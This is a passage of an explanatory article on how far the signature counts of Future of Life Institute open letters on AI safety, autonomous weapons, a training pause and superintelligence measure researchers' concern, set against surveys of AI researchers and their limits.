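The three current totals (11,251, 34,378 and 5,218) add up to 50,847 signatures, but from fewer people, because many signed more than one of the documents. Russell, Hassabis, Musk, Tallinn, Tegmark and Walsh are on all three lists. Hinton, LeCun and Norvig signed both 2015 letters, Bengio signed at least the January letter and the pledge, and the roboticists Allison Okamura and Carme Torras signed at least the July letter and the pledge.

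These are all prominent people, and the overlap among ordinary signers could be larger or smaller. If everyone who signed the January letter or the pledge also signed the July letter, about 34,000 different people signed. If hardly anyone signed twice, the total is nearly 51,000. Narrowing that range would mean matching names across the lists, which is made harder by inconsistent spelling, since the same professor can appear with and without an accent in his first name.

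## How far the totals measure researchers' concern

### Who has cited the totals, and for what

The European Parliament cited the signatures in its resolution of 12 September 2018, which called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It attributed the July 2015 letter to "over 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers" and the pledge to 240 tech organisations and 3,089 individuals, as quoted in Conn's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018). The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives the vote as 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions.

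Parliament used the totals fairly carefully. For the July letter, it gave the number of researchers who signed, although a total more than six times as large was available, and it called the pledge's signatories "individuals". It made no claim about what most researchers think. The European Parliament's motion (2018) lists the letters among its background documents, after an advisory committee's opinion and submissions from various states.

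How much the signatures influenced the vote is unclear. Walsh told Conn it was "great to see politicians listening to scientists and engineers". But a week before the vote, the centre-right EPP group had proposed its own text, which didn't mention the letters. That text, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), warned that too many "self-imposed restrictions" could cost Europe its technological edge. The EPP still joined other groups in tabling the resolution that Parliament adopted.

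CHAI, a Berkeley centre for research on keeping AI under human control, reported in *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that Parliament had cited "CHAI and other members of the AI-risk community" in the clause. The clause mentions neither CHAI nor that community, and a researcher who opposes autonomous weapons may have no particular worries about other AI risks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in the pledge that "Thousands of AI researchers agree" that lethal autonomous weapons could become powerful tools of violence and oppression, but gave no source for the number. It probably came from the July 2015 letter, which over 3,100 researchers had signed by August 2017. Those researchers had endorsed a similar warning about terrorists and dictators, but not this sentence. Researchers who signed the pledge could vouch for their own agreement, but hardly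 for that of thousands of colleagues.

In a more ambitious argument, Belfield treats people who work on AI, or campaign about it, as an "epistemic community", a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy goal. Belfield presents the open letters as examples of this community's activism and judges the community "quite coherent" in some of its aims. Signing a letter is a form of activism, so the signatures are direct evidence of activism, but they are much weaker evidence of coherence because the counts leave out researchers who disagreed with the letters. Belfield acknowledges that other scholars doubted how coherent the community was on military AI.

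### What the signatures do establish

Signatures have an advantage over surveys because they are public. Survey researchers usually promise anonymity, so readers can't look up who answered or ask them what they meant. Anyone can look up Stuart Russell's signature, and he has to defend it to colleagues, students and funders.

A count of verified names also gives a minimum. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed the July letter, so at least about that many were willing to ask for a ban in public, allowing for some misclassified names. That refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher wants a ban. It also supports the claim that a ban had substantial support in the field, if "substantial" means thousands of people, many of them eminent, rather than a majority.

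Signatures can also matter politically when nobody knows what share of a group they represent. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes much of the success of such campaigns to the bargaining power of AI specialists, who were scarce and expensive to replace. An employer may give in to such employees even if only a minority of them object.

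### Who is missing from a count

The share of AI researchers who signed depends heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The 4,500 researchers who had signed the July letter by early 2020 would be 2.7% of that group. This percentage understates support for the letter, because two thirds of the 4,500 had signed by January 2016, when the field was much smaller. Counting only people who publish at the leading conferences would give a far higher percentage.

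Neither percentage would measure support for a ban, because the people who didn't sign include opponents, supporters who never heard of the letter, and people who don't sign open letters. FLI gave researchers no way to register opposition, so its counter would have shown the same number if 3,000 of them had opposed a ban.

A signature can't show mixed feelings either, and these seem common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Some of them might sign a letter about the risks, and others might decline for fear of seeming hostile to the technology.

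Because signers selected themselves, there is little reason to expect them to resemble the rest of the field. People who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to sign, as are people whose friends organized the letter. Signers are therefore probably more concerned than the average researcher, though the counts can't show by how much.

### Signing without agreeing

The best evidence on what signers mean comes from a later FLI letter, which called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors.

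Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had also signed the January 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text.

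The signatories the students heard from mainly wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some wanted to give AI companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted regulators or the public to take notice. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast.

So the people who signed were concerned, but often not about what the text described. Reading each signature as a vote for a pause, or as a prediction of catastrophe, would misrepresent many of them. A count of signatures can also understate concern, because it leaves out people who shared the letter's caution but rejected its solution. Struckman and Kupiec note that their interviews leave out these people too.

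The paper had only 37 contributors, all of whom chose to reply, so it can't show how common each motive was. The 2015 letters may also have attracted fewer reluctant signers, since the January letter in particular contains little to object to. But that is a problem too, because people with opposite views can sign such a letter.

### Oren Etzioni's signature and survey

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is a good example. In December 2014 he published an essay against what he saw as fear-mongering by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces parts of it, including his comparison of AI pursuing its own purposes to a calculator deciding to make its own calculations. Etzioni also warned that "unjustified fears" could lead people to constrain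 AI and lose its benefits.

A month later, Etzioni signed the January 2015 letter. Russell and colleagues printed the letter with a list of prominent signatories, on which he is fifteenth, ahead of Musk and Hawking. Signing did not contradict his earlier position, because the letter only recommends research.

In 2016 Etzioni tried to find out what experts thought about superintelligence, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the method. In March, AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers elected for sustained contributions to the field. It had a single question, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 fellows (41%) answered:

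| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked about a threat. Etzioni had reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and therefore no danger. Russell was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years" himself.

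Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey in which Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that it would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference. "More than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 300, and a person can reasonably worry about something 30 years off. Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over a span of 50 or 100 years or more, so the two sides may have been closer than their headlines suggested. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should use data to assess AI risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't answer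 the complaint about the missing question.

Etzioni and Russell both signed the January letter, so its total of 11,251 includes two people who disagreed in public about how worried experts were. Even with a known denominator and a good response rate, Etzioni's survey couldn't support a claim about concern, because it had no question about concern.

Another signer, Bart Selman, also wanted to calm people down, as Etzioni did. Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science in January 2015 that one of its purposes was to counter press hysteria, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

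### What surveys of researchers add

The most useful survey to compare with the three documents is from autumn 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

The survey had questions close to what all three documents asked for:

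- **More research on safe AI.** 68% wanted AI safety prioritized more than it was. The survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which is close to the wording of the January 2015 letter.
- **Opposition to autonomous weapons.** 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons. By comparison, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% work on military logistics.
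- **Refusing to take part.** Of those who opposed work on the weapons, 75% said they would avoid such work themselves, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to if their organization took it on.

The weapons question was about researchers' work, not a government ban, so it is closer to the pledge than to the July letter. Saying in a survey that you would resign is also easier than resigning.

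Still, unlike the signature totals, these figures support the claim that opposition to building autonomous weapons was common among researchers who had not volunteered for a campaign. The survey also separates objections to these weapons from objections to military AI in general. On Project Maven, most respondents agreed with the Google employees' letter, with 59% supporting Google's decision to withdraw and 9% opposing it.

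The result is weak because 83% of those surveyed didn't answer. The true share strongly opposed to work on the weapons would be 10% if none of the non-respondents were strongly opposed, and 93% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on non-respondents resembling respondents.

Zhang and colleagues could partly check this because they knew whom they had contacted. People who answered had somewhat lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited) and were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't. The authors saw no sign of serious bias. Their check can't rule out that people who cared more about ethics were also more willing to spend 17 minutes on the survey, although the lottery for $250 gift cards may have drawn in a few who cared less.

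Some people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she had skipped a different survey of AI researchers because she doesn't usually respond when strangers email her asking for more work. She thought this could skew the results, and criticized the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics.

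O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the share who started the survey. They expected some self-selection, so the larger sample doesn't make this survey more representative than Zhang and colleagues'.

They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were the most common answers. On a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

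The 3% includes only researchers who put existential risk first, so it leaves out anyone who put it second. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. The published list of worries has no category for autonomous weapons, so the survey can't show whether concern about them has changed since 2019. Respondents were, however, much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education.

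The newest survey suggests more concern. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). This doesn't contradict the 3%, since someone can favour slowing down because of misinformation or job losses. Opinions may also have changed in the two years between the surveys, during which AI advanced a great deal. Like the older figures, the new one is best cited with its sample size and response rate.

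### Why the totals do not form a trend

FLI has continued to publish open letters, and it is tempting to line up their totals by year:

| Launch | Document | Signatures | What signers asked for or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | 11,251 | more research on reliable, beneficial AI |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | 34,378 | a ban on certain weapons |
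| July 2018 | Autonomous weapons pledge | 5,218 | laws, and a promise not to take part |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | 31,810 | a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| February 2024 | Letter to world leaders, with The Elders | 2,672 | action on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI |
| 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 | a prohibition on developing superintelligence |

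The totals in the table make no sense as a measure of concern. If they measured it, concern would have fallen by 85% between 2015 and 2018, recovered by 2023, fallen by 92% within a year and then risen fiftyfold. People who make such comparisons usually leave out the 2024 letter, which FLI wrote with a group of former world leaders. Without it, the last three totals appear to rise steadily.

The letters and the pledge asked for things too different for their totals to be comparable. Someone could be very worried about autonomous weapons and have no objection to superintelligence, or the reverse. Even the two documents on weapons can't be compared directly, because the pledge asked signers to restrict their own conduct. Its lower total therefore can't show that concern about these weapons had faded by 2018. A year later, most of the researchers who answered a survey by Zhang and colleagues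 strongly opposed work on them.

Publicity probably explains much of the rest. The pause letter came out a week after GPT-4, when AI was in the news. FLI had also personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the preceding weeks. The 2025 statement calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition, so the general public was an obvious audience.

Who could sign also varied. Organizations could sign the pledge, and only company founders could sign the August 2017 letter to the United Nations. That letter had 116 signatories, so adding it to the table would make concern appear to drop sharply. The totals also accumulated over different periods, more than eleven years for the January 2015 letter and about one year for the 2025 statement.

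Reported totals for the pause letter also differ. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that it had over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the figure now usually cited is 31,810. The larger number may include signatures that FLI had not yet checked or later rejected. If so, part of the difference between any two totals could come from how strictly FLI checked names at the time.

Results aren't comparable if the people answering are different, even when the wording is identical. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used this wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, but in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

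Measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question several times. The closest example from the period of the three documents is a question about prioritizing AI safety. In a 2016 survey, 47% of researchers wanted it prioritized more, compared with 68% in 2019. But the definition of safety had changed. The 2016 version covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks and gave long-term existential risk as an example, while the 2019 version emphasized robust and trustworthy systems, which more people might support. Zhang and colleagues say the different definitions may explain the increase.
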